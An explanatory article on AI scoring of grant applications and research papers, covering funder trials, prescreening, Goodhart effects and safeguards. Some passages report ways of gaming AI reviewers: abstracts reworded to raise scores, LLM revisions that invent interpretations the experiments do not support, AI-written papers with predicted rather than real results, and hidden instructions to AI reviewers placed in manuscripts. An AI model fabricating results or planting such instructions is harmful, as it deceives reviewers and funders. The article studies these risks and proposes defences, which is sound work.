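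*AI exposes what grant review really measures* (Trattner and LaRosa, 2026) describes a Dutch study of early-career researchers whose review scores were just above or just below the funding threshold. The narrow winners had almost the same scores as the narrow losers but received more than twice as much further funding over the next eight years. Part of the gap arose because the losers were less likely to apply again, and research achievements from the first grant did not appear to explain the gap. A model trained on awards would rate the narrow winners as better researchers. If it also had their funding histories, it would use the effects of the first award as further evidence of quality.

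### The test on ESRC and EPSRC applications

The best evidence on recent applications comes from two British funders, the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC) and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* covers 2,267 applications to four of their 2023 calls, none limited to a particular topic. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which oversees both councils, kept the applications on a secure system without internet access, so the team used six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run offline: four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, DeepSeek R1 32B and Qwen 3 32B. All six are well behind the best models of late 2026.

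The instructions included all six of the councils' main criteria, but the researchers had only the "vision" and "approach" sections of each application. The models therefore had to judge the applicants' ability, the budget, the ethics and the data management with little or no information about these things. This probably lowered their agreement with reviewers, who had the complete applications. It also means the study provides little evidence about how LLMs would respond to an applicant's publication record or university.

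Gemma 3 27B did best, with a mean rank correlation of 0.26 between the average of its ten scores per application and the reviewers' average scores. The table compares the model with individual experts. Reviewers each assessed particular applications, while panellists chose between the shortlisted ones as a group.

| Call | Applications | Gemma and a reviewer | Two reviewers | Gemma and a panellist | Two panellists |
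|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPSRC 1 | 524 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| EPSRC 2 | 709 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| ESRC 1 | 282 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| ESRC 2 | 752 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Mean | | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.38 |

Gemma's scores correlated with an individual reviewer's at 0.186, slightly below the 0.242 between two reviewers. These correlations suggest that a single reviewer would correlate with the average of very many reviewers at roughly √0.242, or 0.49, and Gemma at roughly 0.186 / 0.49, or 0.38.

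This makes it possible to estimate the effect of replacing one of three reviewers with Gemma. If everyone's errors are independent, the average of three reviewers would correlate at about 0.70 with the average of very many reviewers. The correlation would be 0.62 for two reviewers and 0.67 for two reviewers plus Gemma, provided that Gemma's score had less weight than a reviewer's. Adding Gemma would recover more than half of the correlation lost by dropping the third reviewer. But this calculation treats the reviewers' shared preferences as correct. It also ignores the fact that an applicant may get a different reviewer next time but would face the same biases from Gemma in every funding call.

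The gap between Gemma and the panellists is much larger, but the comparison isn't fair. Panellists had the reviewers' scores and comments before scoring, which probably made them agree more with each other. They also scored only shortlisted applications, which tend to differ less in quality. Still, the results don't support replacing the panel with a model, and the study doesn't recommend it.

The study suggests that LLM scores might help a funder reject the weakest applications early. Given two applications, Gemma's scores and the reviewers' average scores would favour the same one 57% to 61% of the time, depending on the funding call. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, rejecting the fifth of applications that Gemma scored lowest would remove about 10% of those that the reviewers scored in the top fifth, compared with 20% if the rejections were random.

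A funder also couldn't apply its usual cut-off to Gemma's scores. In the first EPSRC call, reviewers' scores averaged 4.37 out of 6 with a standard deviation of 0.82, while Gemma's averaged 4.70 with a standard deviation of 0.29. Rejecting applications that scored below 4 would eliminate about a third of them using the reviewers' scores, but only about 1% using Gemma's.

The study measured agreement but didn't test what the models relied on. A correlation of 0.26 is low enough that topic and style could account for all of it. The University of Sheffield's page for the project behind the study, *Can Large Language Models support research grant peer review*, lists an investigation of equality and inclusion among the project's aims.

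### How wording relates to awards

Funders' records give some idea of which features a trained model might use. In *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science*, Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024) counted uses of 139 promotional words, such as "unique", "revolutionary" and "unprecedented", in grant applications. The sample was 13,520 applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder, and 3,210 from one American university to the NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF).

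Promotional words made up about 1% of a typical application. At Novo Nordisk, each additional percentage point was associated with about 46% higher odds of funding, after controlling for the applicant's record, the amount requested, readability and other features. The result was similar in the American data.

An extra percentage point would double the usual number of promotional words. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success*, studied medical applications to Novo Nordisk and the NIH, and give the standard deviation as about 0.4 points. An increase of that size would raise a 17% chance of funding to about 19%. The raw difference between funded and unfunded applications was only about 0.04 points at each funder (1.02% against 0.98% at Novo Nordisk, and 0.93% against 0.89% at the NIH). Someone who had to pick the funded application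 from a pair, and always chose the one with more promotional words, would be right only about 53% of the time.

Neither study shows that adding these words would help an applicant. More promotional applications also tended to cite unusual combinations of earlier work, which Peng and colleagues used to measure innovativeness. When such projects won funding, the resulting papers tended to appear in more highly cited journals. Applicants with better ideas may have more reason to promote them. The list also includes words such as "international", "interdisciplinary" and "reproducible", which may just describe the project.

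Peng and colleagues replaced promotional words with neutral ones, such as "revolutionary" with "different". This resembles a counterfactual rewrite, but they used a language model to measure how positive the text sounded instead of asking reviewers to score it. When they replaced all the promotional words, about 90% of the NIH and NSF applications sounded significantly less positive. But a positive tone doesn't seem to explain which applications were funded, because it no longer predicted funding once the regression included the percentage of promotional words.

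Wording has also been associated with higher scores but not with better results. Kolev, Fuentes-Medel and Murray (2019), in *Is Blinded Review Enough*, studied applications to the Gates Foundation from 2008 to 2017, which reviewers scored without knowing who the applicants were. Women still received significantly lower scores than men, and neither their choice of topic nor the available measures of applicant quality explained the gap.

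Part of the explanation seems to be that women used more "narrow" words, which are common in some topics but rare in others, and fewer "broad" words, which are common across many topics. In the analysis of 6,794 proposals, narrow words were associated with lower scores and broad words with higher ones, according to FHI 360's *Do I write like a girl*. This seems to contradict the usual advice to be specific.

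The wording that predicted higher scores did not predict more innovative work later. Women's scientific output rose more than men's after a successful application. This may be because reviewers underrated the women's proposals, or because the women had less money from other sources, so a grant made more difference to them.

### What a model trained on these decisions would learn

If the Gates Foundation had trained a model on its reviewers' scores, the model would have learned to favour broad words, because they helped predict the scores even though they didn't predict better research. This is a shortcut in the strict sense. Hiding applicants' names wouldn't have prevented it, because the reviewers didn't have the names either. Testing the model on other applications from the same programme wouldn't have revealed it.

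Promotional words are a more ambiguous proxy because they were also associated with innovativeness. At Novo Nordisk, they made up about 1.2% of the youngest applicants' text and 0.8% of the oldest applicants', and 1.0% of men's text and 0.9% of women's. If a model weighted these words as Qiu and colleagues' regression suggests, then among otherwise equal applications, the youngest applicants would have about 17% higher odds than the oldest, and men about 4% higher odds than women.

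The same model would probably not give higher scores for novelty itself, since Peng and colleagues found that the estimated novelty of a Novo Nordisk application didn't predict funding. If the model also had the applicants' records, its scores would probably depend much more on those than on wording, because past academic performance and past grants accounted for most of the variation that Qiu and colleagues' regression explained.

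These patterns may already be out of date. The Novo Nordisk data end in 2022, and Trattner and LaRosa argue that polished prose reveals less about an application now that so many applicants use AI. A model trained on older awards would keep rewarding the wording that was associated with success when those awards were made.

### Screening at the "la Caixa" Foundation

The "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona was a pioneer of machine triage. Its main health research programme typically gets 500 to 700 applications a year and funds about one in twenty. Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues (2024), in *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals*, describe how the foundation screens them before peer review:

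1. Three language models learn from the full texts of past proposals and the scores that reviewers gave them. The models have no personal information about the applicants.
2. Each model puts each new application in a bottom, middle or top class. In 2023, the bottom class meant a score below 5.54 on a scale from 1 to 8, and the top class a score above 6.19.
3. The system flags an application only if all three models put it in the bottom class.
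4. Two experienced reviewers read each flagged application. If either has a reasonable doubt about rejecting it, it goes to peer review with the rest.

The foundation's paper shows that the models learned from the scores of both weak and strong proposals. Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, a summary of a report in *Nature*, instead describes the system as trained on successful applications.

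In 2022, the foundation ran the models alongside its normal process without letting them affect any decision. It began using them in its decisions in 2023. The 2025 figures come from Briefly.

| Round | Applications | Flagged | Rescued by a reviewer | Rejected before peer review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (trial) | 546 | 116 | 30 (26%) | 86 (hypothetical) |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 (36%) | 63 |
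| 2025 | 714 | 122 | 46 (38%) | 76 |

In 2025, screening reduced the number of applications sent to peer review by 11%. Of the 638 that remained, 34 won funding.

The models score proposals by their statistical similarity to past ones, not by written criteria, so the foundation warned its reviewers that the models might flag good applications for being unusual. It also hid one section of a proposal at a time to see what affected the predictions. One proposal's score rose when the section on ethical and social issues was hidden. The test doesn't show whether that section was poor or just used words associated with low scores. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues consider the difficulty of explaining predictions the system's main limitation.

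### What the rescue rate shows about errors

The 38% rescue rate in 2025 is not the models' error rate, because a single doubtful reviewer is enough to rescue an application. If each reviewer independently had doubts about rejecting 21% of the flagged applications, they would rescue 38% between them. The foundation also told reviewers that wrongly rejecting a good application was worse than sending a weak one to peer review, so they probably rescued some weak ones.

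The results from the first two rounds suggest most of the rescues made no difference. None of the 30 applications rescued in the trial had reached the interview stage of the normal process. One of the 35 rescued in 2023 did, but it didn't win funding. At the programme's usual success rate, 65 average applications would have won about three grants, so the rescued applications were probably weaker than average, though some may have deserved a full review.

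The rescue rate misses the most important errors, which are good applications that the models flagged and both reviewers agreed to reject. The foundation didn't send the 76 applications rejected in 2025 to peer review, so nobody knows how they would have done. Inés Bouzón-Arnáiz of the foundation told *Nature* that the screening removes proposals with "no chance of being finally selected". But only about 5% of applications succeed, so a filter that rejected 76 at random would remove only about four winners and would seem to be right about 95% of the time.

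The 2022 trial is better evidence, because every flagged application also went through the normal process. The screening would have rejected 86 applications, one of which won a grant. Rejecting 86 at random would have removed about four winners on average, and would have removed one or none only about 6% of the time. The system probably does much better than chance, though the evidence comes from only one round.

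The lost winner shows how the human check can fail. Its description was very different from those of most successful projects, and the peer reviewers had mixed opinions because they thought its impact might be too local. The models flagged it, and both screening reviewers agreed. The screening reviewers also read 13 applications that no model had flagged, and wrongly rejected a future winner among them, another unusual project. Pressure to agree with the models may explain some of these mistakes, but people who read quickly and know what usually wins could miss unusual projects even without the models.

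Errors like these could also affect later rounds. The foundation plans to retrain the models every year. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues expect to label applications that the screening rejected as bottom class, even though those applications have no peer-review scores. If the system wrongly rejects an unusual proposal one year, it could therefore learn to flag similar ones the next. In 2024, applicants could not appeal.

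### CRANE's AI-only rejections

CRANE (2026), a British cybersecurity research network, told applicants in its call for proposals that it might use AI tools "in initial assessment". It said that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and that a panel would make the final ranking decisions. The network had about £580,000 of EPSRC money to award, with at most £50,000 for each project.

In September, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that an AI tool had rejected half the applications to a CRANE funding call before anyone had read them. UKRI, which supports CRANE, was criticised in the same month that it announced changes to its own grant assessment in response to generative AI. By early October, CRANE had promised to review all the applications again, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected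 by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

CRANE rejected a much larger share of its applications than la Caixa did, and had no human check. The call included no information about the tool's accuracy. If the tool agreed with reviewers about as well as Gemma 3 27B did in the ESRC and EPSRC study, rejecting the bottom half would have removed about a third of the applications that reviewers would have put in the top fifth. The tool may have been more accurate than that, but even a fairly good scorer will reject many strong applications if it rejects half of all applications.

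*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* suggests that funders might accept AI decisions without human review for small grants, where experts' time could cost too much relative to the award. CRANE's grants were small, but the reaction shows that many academics didn't accept this trade-off, at least when the call had led them to expect human reviewers.

If the reviewers in the new review don't know which applications the tool rejected, the number of those applications that win funding would show what the original process would have lost.

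### ARPA-H's pilot

The US Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) is trying a more limited use of LLMs in two programmes, one on AI agents for heart patients and the other on AI tools for biomedical research. The agency explains in *Use of AI tools in ADVOCATE proposal reviews* and *Use of AI tools in IGoR proposal reviews* that LLMs will organise and summarise applicants' "solution summaries" and pick out the key information. Human experts will make all the evaluations and decisions.

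These LLMs could affect who gets funded, even though they don't give scores and so aren't learned scorers. If a summary leaves out what makes a proposal original, an expert who relies on it may reject the proposal for lacking originality. ARPA-H doesn't specify whether its experts will always read the original documents. Errors in summaries would be harder to detect than wrong scores, because there would be no machine score to compare with the experts' scores.

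## How authors can raise a score without improving the research

Careers depend on grants and publications, so once a scorer influences who gets them, authors have a reason to find out what raises their scores. If the score depends on a proxy for quality, such as writing style, changing the proxy is often easier than improving the research. The more authors do this, the less well the proxy indicates quality.

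This is an example of Goodhart's law. *APRES* (2026), which describes an AI system for revising papers, gives the popular version, that a measure that becomes a target "ceases to be a good measure". Economic models give a more precise version, according to Zheng (2026) in *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?*. They predict that a proxy deserves less weight as it gets easier to manipulate and as authors differ more in how much they manipulate it.

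Suppose that half of 1,000 papers are good and that the phrase "here we show" appears in 70% of the good papers and 30% of the weak ones. A scorer then starts giving higher scores to papers that contain the phrase, and some authors who hadn't used it add it.

| | Papers with the phrase | Share that are good | Papers without it | Share that are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scorer | 500 | 70% | 500 | 30% |
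| Half of the other authors add it | 750 | 57% | 250 | 30% |
| Mostly authors of weak papers add it | 810 | 47% | 190 | 63% |

In the last row, authors add the phrase to 20% of the good papers that lacked it and 80% of the weak ones. The phrase is now a sign of weak research, although the research in all 1,000 papers has not changed. A model trained on the original papers would still give higher scores to papers with the phrase.

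### Cheap changes and costly ones

Authors can change the wording or length of an abstract in minutes, but changing their topic, method, journal or collaborators can take years. These quick edits mostly make the scores less accurate, though exaggerated claims can also mislead readers. The slower changes may do more harm to science because they affect which research gets done.

In their report on the REF experiment, Thelwall and colleagues expected that letting a trained model score half of the older articles in the most predictable fields would create "moderate" incentives to publish in highly cited areas and high-impact journals, to work in large, successful teams, and perhaps to use prestigious methods. The options they considered that relied less on the models would create only mild incentives of the same kind.

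If many researchers followed these incentives, fewer would work on little-cited subjects, however important, and new journals would struggle to attract good papers. Some focus group members saw the REF's ability to recognise excellent work in unexpected places as one of its strengths, and a model trained on journals and track records might weaken that ability. Not everyone could adapt to the incentives. For example, the report says that academics with communication problems who prefer to work alone might lose marks for having no co-authors.

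Some of the proxies that usually take a lot of effort to improve can also be faked easily. A team can add a well-known colleague who did little of the work (gift authorship), or a group of researchers can agree to cite each other (a citation cartel). Thelwall and colleagues listed both practices among their reasons for not using the predictions.

The effect might be small, because the models used so many inputs that no single change guaranteed a higher predicted score, and because experts would still have scored most articles. In fields such as chemistry, where researchers publish many papers a year, the models might mainly have affected which papers universities submitted. But focus group members warned that universities might try to change anything they could control, even if it mattered very little.

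### How safe research could take over

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, use game theory to model how these incentives could sustain themselves. Authors choose between exploratory research, which reviewers may not appreciate, and safer research aimed at acceptance. Reviewers choose between careful assessment and quick assessment based on proxies. If y is the share of assessments that rely on proxies, the advantage to an author of choosing safe research is

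α + βy

where α is the advantage when all reviewers are careful, and β is how much it grows if they all switch to proxies.

In an invented example, acceptance is worth 10 units to an author, and a safe paper takes 0.5 units less effort than an exploratory one. Careful reviewers accept 40% of exploratory papers and 25% of safe ones, while reviewers who use proxies accept 20% and 45%. Then α is −1 and β is 4, so authors gain more on average from safe research once more than a quarter of assessments rely on proxies. If AI reduces the effort of producing safe papers by another 0.5 units, the threshold falls to an eighth.

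When papers are easier to produce, reviewers can also have more of them to review, which gives them a reason to work faster and rely more on proxies. Under some conditions, the model therefore has two stable outcomes, one with exploratory research and careful review, and the other with safe research and quick review. A field can stay in the second because neither authors nor reviewers gain by changing on their own.

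Liu and colleagues used illustrative numbers, so their model shows how this could happen but is not evidence that it is happening. They cite a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals that fits their concern about exploratory research. Human evaluators were more likely to select the proposals that people had rated as more novel, but GPT-4o was not.

### Do AI reviewers prefer AI writing?

Authors can now have an LLM write or polish a paper, and an LLM reviewer may score the result higher than a person would. For *LLM-REVal*, the simulation described earlier, Li and colleagues had an AI system write a paper to match each of the 100 human-written papers, using the same keywords. The system searched the literature, proposed an idea and designed experiments, but predicted the results instead of running the experiments. DeepSeek-R1 then reviewed all 200 papers, and those with an average score of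 at least 6 out of 10 counted as accepted.

| | Human-written papers | AI-written papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.94 | 6.21 |
| Scored higher than the competing paper | 26% | 66% |
| Accepted | 49% | 78% |

The AI reviewer accepted more than three-quarters of the papers with made-up results. Reviewers based on GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 showed the same preference for AI-written papers. Made-up results could also deceive human reviewers, who usually see only what the authors report.

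People who compared 15 of the pairs preferred the human-written paper in 56.7% of cases and the AI-written one in 33.3%. However, Li and colleagues chose the 15 pairs with the largest gaps between the two scores. The AI reviewer was probably wrong more often about those pairs than about the rest, so people might disagree with it less across all 100.

The test of polishing is more relevant to ordinary authors. An LLM reworded human-written papers paragraph by paragraph, with instructions to keep the content the same. With 40% of the text polished, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. These seem to have been weaker papers, since the average for all 100 human-written papers was 5.94 before polishing. Papers chosen for their low scores tend to score higher when rescored, by luck alone. But scores also rose with the share of text polished, which luck wouldn't explain.

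Larger studies of real reviews don't clearly support a preference for AI authorship. Liu and colleagues cite an analysis by Sharma and colleagues of more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews. AI-assisted reviews appeared to favor AI-assisted papers, but differences in the papers' quality explained the pattern. That analysis and the polishing test could both be right, since a reviewer can respond to certain wording whoever wrote it.

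### Rewriting for 25 cents

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) tested automatic rewriting on 60 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 papers. An LLM revised each paper in response to an AI review, without any new experiments, and AI reviewers scored the new version. Across 24 combinations of instructions, rewriting models and reviewing models, scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a 1-to-10 scale. Rewriting a paper cost about $0.25.

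The rewritten papers contained more emphatic words and more hedges. Hedges lowered scores in the experiment by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, so other changes must have outweighed any penalty for hedging. The rewriting model had the first review, so it could respond to specific objections.

Rewriting can help readers by making explanations clearer, and in *LLM-REVal*, text revisions improved 81 of the 174 problems that rewriting could have addressed. But Baumann and colleagues found that the more substantial changes were mostly inventions, such as interpretations that the experiments didn't support. Those would leave a reader worse off, even though the average score went up.

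The rewritten papers also became more alike. The average similarity between their abstracts and introductions, measured from numerical representations of the text, rose by 6.5%. If many authors rewrote their papers this way, reviewers would find it harder to tell the papers apart by their writing.

Some authors have gone further and hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts, which most conferences forbid.

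### Does good writing still indicate good research?

Writing well used to take time and skill, so polished prose revealed something about the authors, if not much about their research. With LLMs, authors can now produce it with little effort. Goodhart's law predicts that the link between polished prose and quality will weaken, and there is now some evidence that it has.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues studied 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2025). They used word patterns in the abstracts to estimate which authors had used an LLM. Among papers from 2023 onwards without signs of LLM use, those with more complex writing were more likely to appear in a journal or conference by June 2024, but among LLM-assisted papers, those with more complex writing were less likely to. The same pattern held for promotional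 language.

The reversal resembles the last row of the earlier table, where the papers that gain the proxy are mostly weak. It also appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, so the short time available for publication can't fully explain it. But the study can't show that LLM use caused the reversal, because the detection method is imperfect and authors who use LLMs may differ from others in many ways.

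Zheng used 124,615 reviews of 32,638 ICLR submissions from 2018 to 2025 to examine whether human reviewers still reward elaborate vocabulary. The main measure was the abstract's use of nontechnical words with three or more syllables. If the link between these words and scores weakens, either the reviewers or the papers may have changed.

To separate these explanations, Zheng used a "frozen rater", a set of 81,850 machine reviews of the submissions. One family of LLMs had produced them all in early 2025 with the same prompt. Because the frozen rater applied one standard to every year, changes in how its scores relate to long words must come from the papers. The change in human preferences is then

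(change in the human coefficient) − (change in the frozen rater's coefficient)

where each coefficient measures how strongly long words go with high scores, after controlling for abstract length and other features of the text.

The human coefficient fell from 0.142 in 2018 to −0.015 in 2025, while the frozen rater's hardly changed, from 0.080 to 0.082. Zheng repeated the analysis with 40 random lists of words and found no comparable drop, so human scores had not become less related to wording in general. Human reviewers continued to favour abstracts with varied sentence lengths, but this variation made no clear difference to the frozen rater's scores.

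The timing doesn't fit ChatGPT's release perfectly. The human coefficient had already fallen to 0.018 in 2020, then recovered to 0.080 in 2022 before dropping again. Authors wrote the 2023 submissions before the release, but reviewers read them after it. Use of long words didn't jump until 2024, so reviewers may have reacted before the papers changed, or something else may have affected the reviewers.

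It is also possible that reviewers' preferences didn't change. If reviewers judge the research and ignore vocabulary, their coefficient will still fall when long words become more common in weak papers, as Kusumegi and colleagues' results suggest. A machine that responds to the words themselves would not show the same fall. Zheng's method assumes that changes in the papers don't push the two coefficients in opposite directions. Random lists of words can't fully test this assumption, because authors don't use those words to make weak research look better.

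Under either explanation, a scorer that nobody updates can keep rewarding a feature that has lost its value, and comparing the scorer's ratings with experts' ratings may not reveal the problem. The frozen rater's scores correlated with human scores at 0.245, which Zheng considers close to the usual agreement between human reviewers.

However, adding long words probably wouldn't raise an author's score. The frozen rater's coefficient is only a correlation, and more sophisticated language barely changed ratings in the rewriting experiment described earlier.

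Kusumegi and colleagues warn that as good writing becomes a weaker sign of good research, editors and reviewers may rely more on authors' reputations and universities. Authors would then have less reason to polish their prose and more reason to seek prestige, which is harder to gain. This would hurt researchers at less famous universities just as LLMs make it easier for them to write well.

### What changes when the reviewer is a machine

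Authors have always written for reviewers. Grant applicants promote their ideas, and focus group members in the REF project said universities already tried to game the system. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that groups of human reviewers have colluded to help each other's papers.

Human reviewers have different tastes, and authors rarely know who will review their work. Suppose half of all reviewers add half a point for a bold claim and the rest subtract half a point. On average, the author gains nothing by making the claim. If every funder used the same model, and that model added half a point for bold claims, the author would gain half a point every time.

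Using several models might not solve this. In Baumann and colleagues' simulation, AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human reviewers' scores. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that rewording only the abstract could raise AI review scores, and the gains could carry over to other models and instructions.

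Authors and universities can also get a score from a publicly available model before they submit, which they can't do with a REF panel. Focus group members expected that universities might use predicted scores to choose which articles to submit. Suppose the model's scores reflect merit and its own consistent errors equally, and a university picks articles that score one point above average. Typically, half a point of that comes from merit and half from error, so independent experts would put the articles only about half a point above average. If the same model did the official scoring, the same errors would recur and the university would keep the extra half point.

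## Safeguards and the evidence for them

Funders and universities can try to limit these problems by hiding parts of a document from the scorer, changing how the model produces its scores, testing the system before using it, or restricting what its scores decide. Researchers have measured the benefits of only a few of these safeguards. Averaging scores has the most evidence behind it, but it reduces only random variation, not bias.

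### Hiding names, journals and funding

If a scorer never receives an author's name, university or publication record, those details can't affect its scores. Deleting them would have prevented the effects that Macharla Vasu and colleagues found when they changed only a paper's invented author.

Removing names works less well when the rest of the text contains the same information. GPT-4o mini recognised who had written some *PNAS* papers without being given the names. Women's grant applications to the Gates Foundation still scored lower than men's, although reviewers didn't have applicants' names.

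Deleting applicants' details from a grant application also removes information the panel needs to judge whether the team can do the work. A funder could have the machine score only the research plan and leave human reviewers to assess the team. Those reviewers may also favour famous universities, but the machine wouldn't add to that bias.

A trained model may lose little accuracy when journal information is deleted. In chemistry, the Wolverhampton team's models did best without it. House style is much harder to remove, and traces of it remained after the team tried to clean the text.

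Funding statements are easy to delete from most papers, and assessors rarely need them. One exception is a drug trial paid for by the drug's manufacturer, where the funding is a reason to read the methods more sceptically. It is still unknown whether deleting these statements would change any scores.

### Rewriting every document in one style

A funder could also have an LLM rewrite every document in the same plain style before scoring. This would target hedges, boosters, claims of novelty and polished prose, but not topic or method.

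The existing experiments mostly show how rewriting could go wrong. When Baumann and colleagues had an LLM revise papers to improve their scores, it invented interpretations that the papers' experiments didn't support. In the study of confident and cautious wording, rewriting seems to have lowered some scores whatever the style. If every score fell equally, the ranking wouldn't change, but a rewriter that garbled mathematical papers more than others would put mathematicians at a disadvantage.

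The rewriter also has to identify which hedges affect the meaning. Replacing "may reduce deaths" with "reduces deaths" changes the finding, but if "may" stays, the scorer can still penalise it.

The confident and cautious versions of the 504 machine learning papers would make a good test of neutral rewriting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the two versions 0.41 points apart on average. If neutral rewriting works, that gap should almost disappear when both versions are rewritten before scoring, and the scores should still agree with human reviewers' scores about as well as before.

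### Averaging runs and models

Averaging repeated runs reduces the luck of each run but leaves the model's own consistent error, called d earlier. To see how far adding other models helps, split d into two parts, c and g, so that a model's score is

score = q + c + g + u

where c is the error that all the models share, g is the error particular to one model, and q and u are merit and luck as before. Averaging several models reduces g but not c.

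Suppose the standard deviations of c, g and u are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 points, and the three errors are independent.

| Scores averaged | Typical error |
|---|---|
| One run of one model | 0.62 |
| 30 runs of one model | 0.37 |
| 6 runs of each of five models | 0.33 |
| Unlimited runs and models | 0.30 |

Most of the gain comes from running one model repeatedly, and adding four more models helps only a little. How far this applies to real scorers depends on how much of their error they share. In Baumann and colleagues' simulation, AI reviewers agreed with each other much more than with people. This suggests that they share much of their error, although noise in the human scores also contributes to the difference.

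In Thelwall and Mohammadi's tests on papers, averaging scores improved agreement with experts. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* reports that scores became useful only after averaging and ranking. But neither study shows that averaged scores depend less on proxies for quality.

### Ranking only within a field

If a scorer favours some topics, a funder can compare each document only with others on the same topic. Take the earlier example of 500 papers on topic A, of which 350 are good, and 500 on topic B, of which 150 are good. A conference that accepts the half with the highest scores gets 350 good papers whether it uses the scorer based only on topic or the one based on merit.

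Now suppose the conference accepts 250 papers on each topic. The topic scorer gives all the papers on a topic the same score, so the conference has to choose among them at random and gets about 250 good papers. With the merit scorer, it still gets about 322. The rule therefore reveals when a scorer measures only the topic, but if the scorer is sound and topic A really is better, the conference accepts about 28 fewer good papers than it would without the rule. If the experts had overrated topic A, the rule would remove an unfair advantage.

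Xu and colleagues' results support this kind of comparison, because papers in different areas of machine learning had different chances of acceptance at the same average score. But grouping by broad field isn't enough. The REF already assesses each field separately, yet within clinical medicine a study of patients still competes with a study of genes. Narrower groups bring other problems, such as where to put interdisciplinary work and how to stop authors from choosing the easiest category.

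### Penalising proxies in training

Developers can also train a model to avoid a known proxy. They add a penalty to the usual training error:

(1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), sᵢ) + λ × r²

Here r is the correlation between the model's scores and the proxy, and λ sets how much weight the developers give to reducing it. This method can also remove real differences in quality. If randomised trials really are better than other studies by 0.4 points on average, removing the correlation would take away those points.

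For writing style, developers can avoid this problem by penalising the difference between two versions of the same paper:

(1/n) Σ [L(f(xᵢ), sᵢ) + λ(f(xᵢ′) − f(xᵢ″))²]

where xᵢ′ is the confident version and xᵢ″ the cautious one. A good study can still get a high score, as long as it gets about the same score in both versions. This can't work for topic, because nobody can write the same study on two topics.

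No published study has tested either penalty on a research scorer. Both require a model that the institution can train, which rules out many commercial LLMs. A penalty on one proxy can also push the model towards another. A model penalised for relying on the phrase "here we show" may learn to use sentence length instead, or a combination of words that nobody has listed.

### Tests before use

Counterfactual rewrites and comparisons between groups can reveal problems before a scorer affects anyone, as they already have for several LLMs. If scores for the same text vary between runs by about 0.5 points, as Claude Sonnet 4.6's did, scoring both versions of about 390 papers gives an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.1 points. This calculation assumes that the effect is the same for every paper. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* reports that a full AI review at the AAAI conference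 cost less than a dollar per paper. At that price, the 780 reviews would cost less than $800.

An institution should publish more than a correlation with expert scores. Applicants need to know how often the scorer rejects applications that experts rate highly, and whether it does so more often for some groups. Both figures depend on the experts' judgement, so they can't reveal a bias that the experts share. Applicants also need to know how much a score changes when testers rewrite an application to alter each proxy for quality, such as writing style. These tests can reveal a shared bias, at least for features that the testers thought of and could change.

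UKRI plans to start with a retrospective trial, run with the UK Metascience Unit, which studies how research funding works. The trial will compare AI assessments of past applications with the decisions people made. This puts no applicant at risk, but close agreement wouldn't rule out reliance on proxies for quality. UKRI also has data that outside researchers usually lack, including unsuccessful applications and individual reviewers' scores. It could use these data to check agreement within topics, compare results for different groups of applicants, and test how AI scores rewritten proposals.

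A good test result applies only to the system tested. A new model version or reworded criteria could bring back a bias, so the institution would have to repeat the tests.

### Proving which model produced a score

Applicants also need some assurance that the funder used the system it tested. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes a record that an outsider could check:

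1. The agency computes a digital fingerprint of the application, which would change if anyone altered the file. Software then strips out hidden text, computes a second fingerprint and logs anything suspicious, such as an instruction to give the maximum score.
2. The agency loads the model, the criteria and the prompt into a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even the computer's operator can't read. The processor signs a fingerprint of what it has loaded.
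3. An outside verifier compares this with the fingerprint of the approved system, which the agency has published in advance.
4. The model scores the application, and the environment signs the result before releasing it.
5. The agency stores the record in a log where auditors can detect later changes.

The record would help an applicant who suspects that someone switched the model or changed the score. It would not stop the model from using topic or style as a proxy for quality. Bicakci says that a biased model or badly written criteria would pass every check. The proposal is only a design, with no trial or measured costs.

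Bicakci wants to keep the model and the detailed criteria secret, so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to them. Secrecy may be less effective than Bicakci assumes, because Li, Zhang and colleagues found that rewording an abstract could raise scores from other models too. Secrecy would also stop outside researchers from running the kind of experiments that uncovered most of the known biases.

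*Attestable Audits* (2025), a paper on AI safety testing, describes running tests on a confidential model inside trusted hardware, so that others can verify the results without getting the model. An auditor could run counterfactual rewrites on a scoring model in the same way, though everyone would still have to trust the company that made the hardware.

### AI reviews as advice

Many institutions promise that AI will only advise people. The largest test of this arrangement is the AAAI's 2026 conference, which used 22,977 clearly labelled AI reviews. Each paper also received at least two human reviews, and the conference didn't replace any human reviewers with AI. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations, but senior reviewers could read them when deciding which papers went on to the second phase.

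The system examined each paper in five stages, drafted a review, then criticised and revised the draft. To evaluate it, the organisers had an LLM plant flaws in papers from the previous year's conference. They then compared the full system with the same kind of model given a single prompt. The table shows how often each found the planted flaw.

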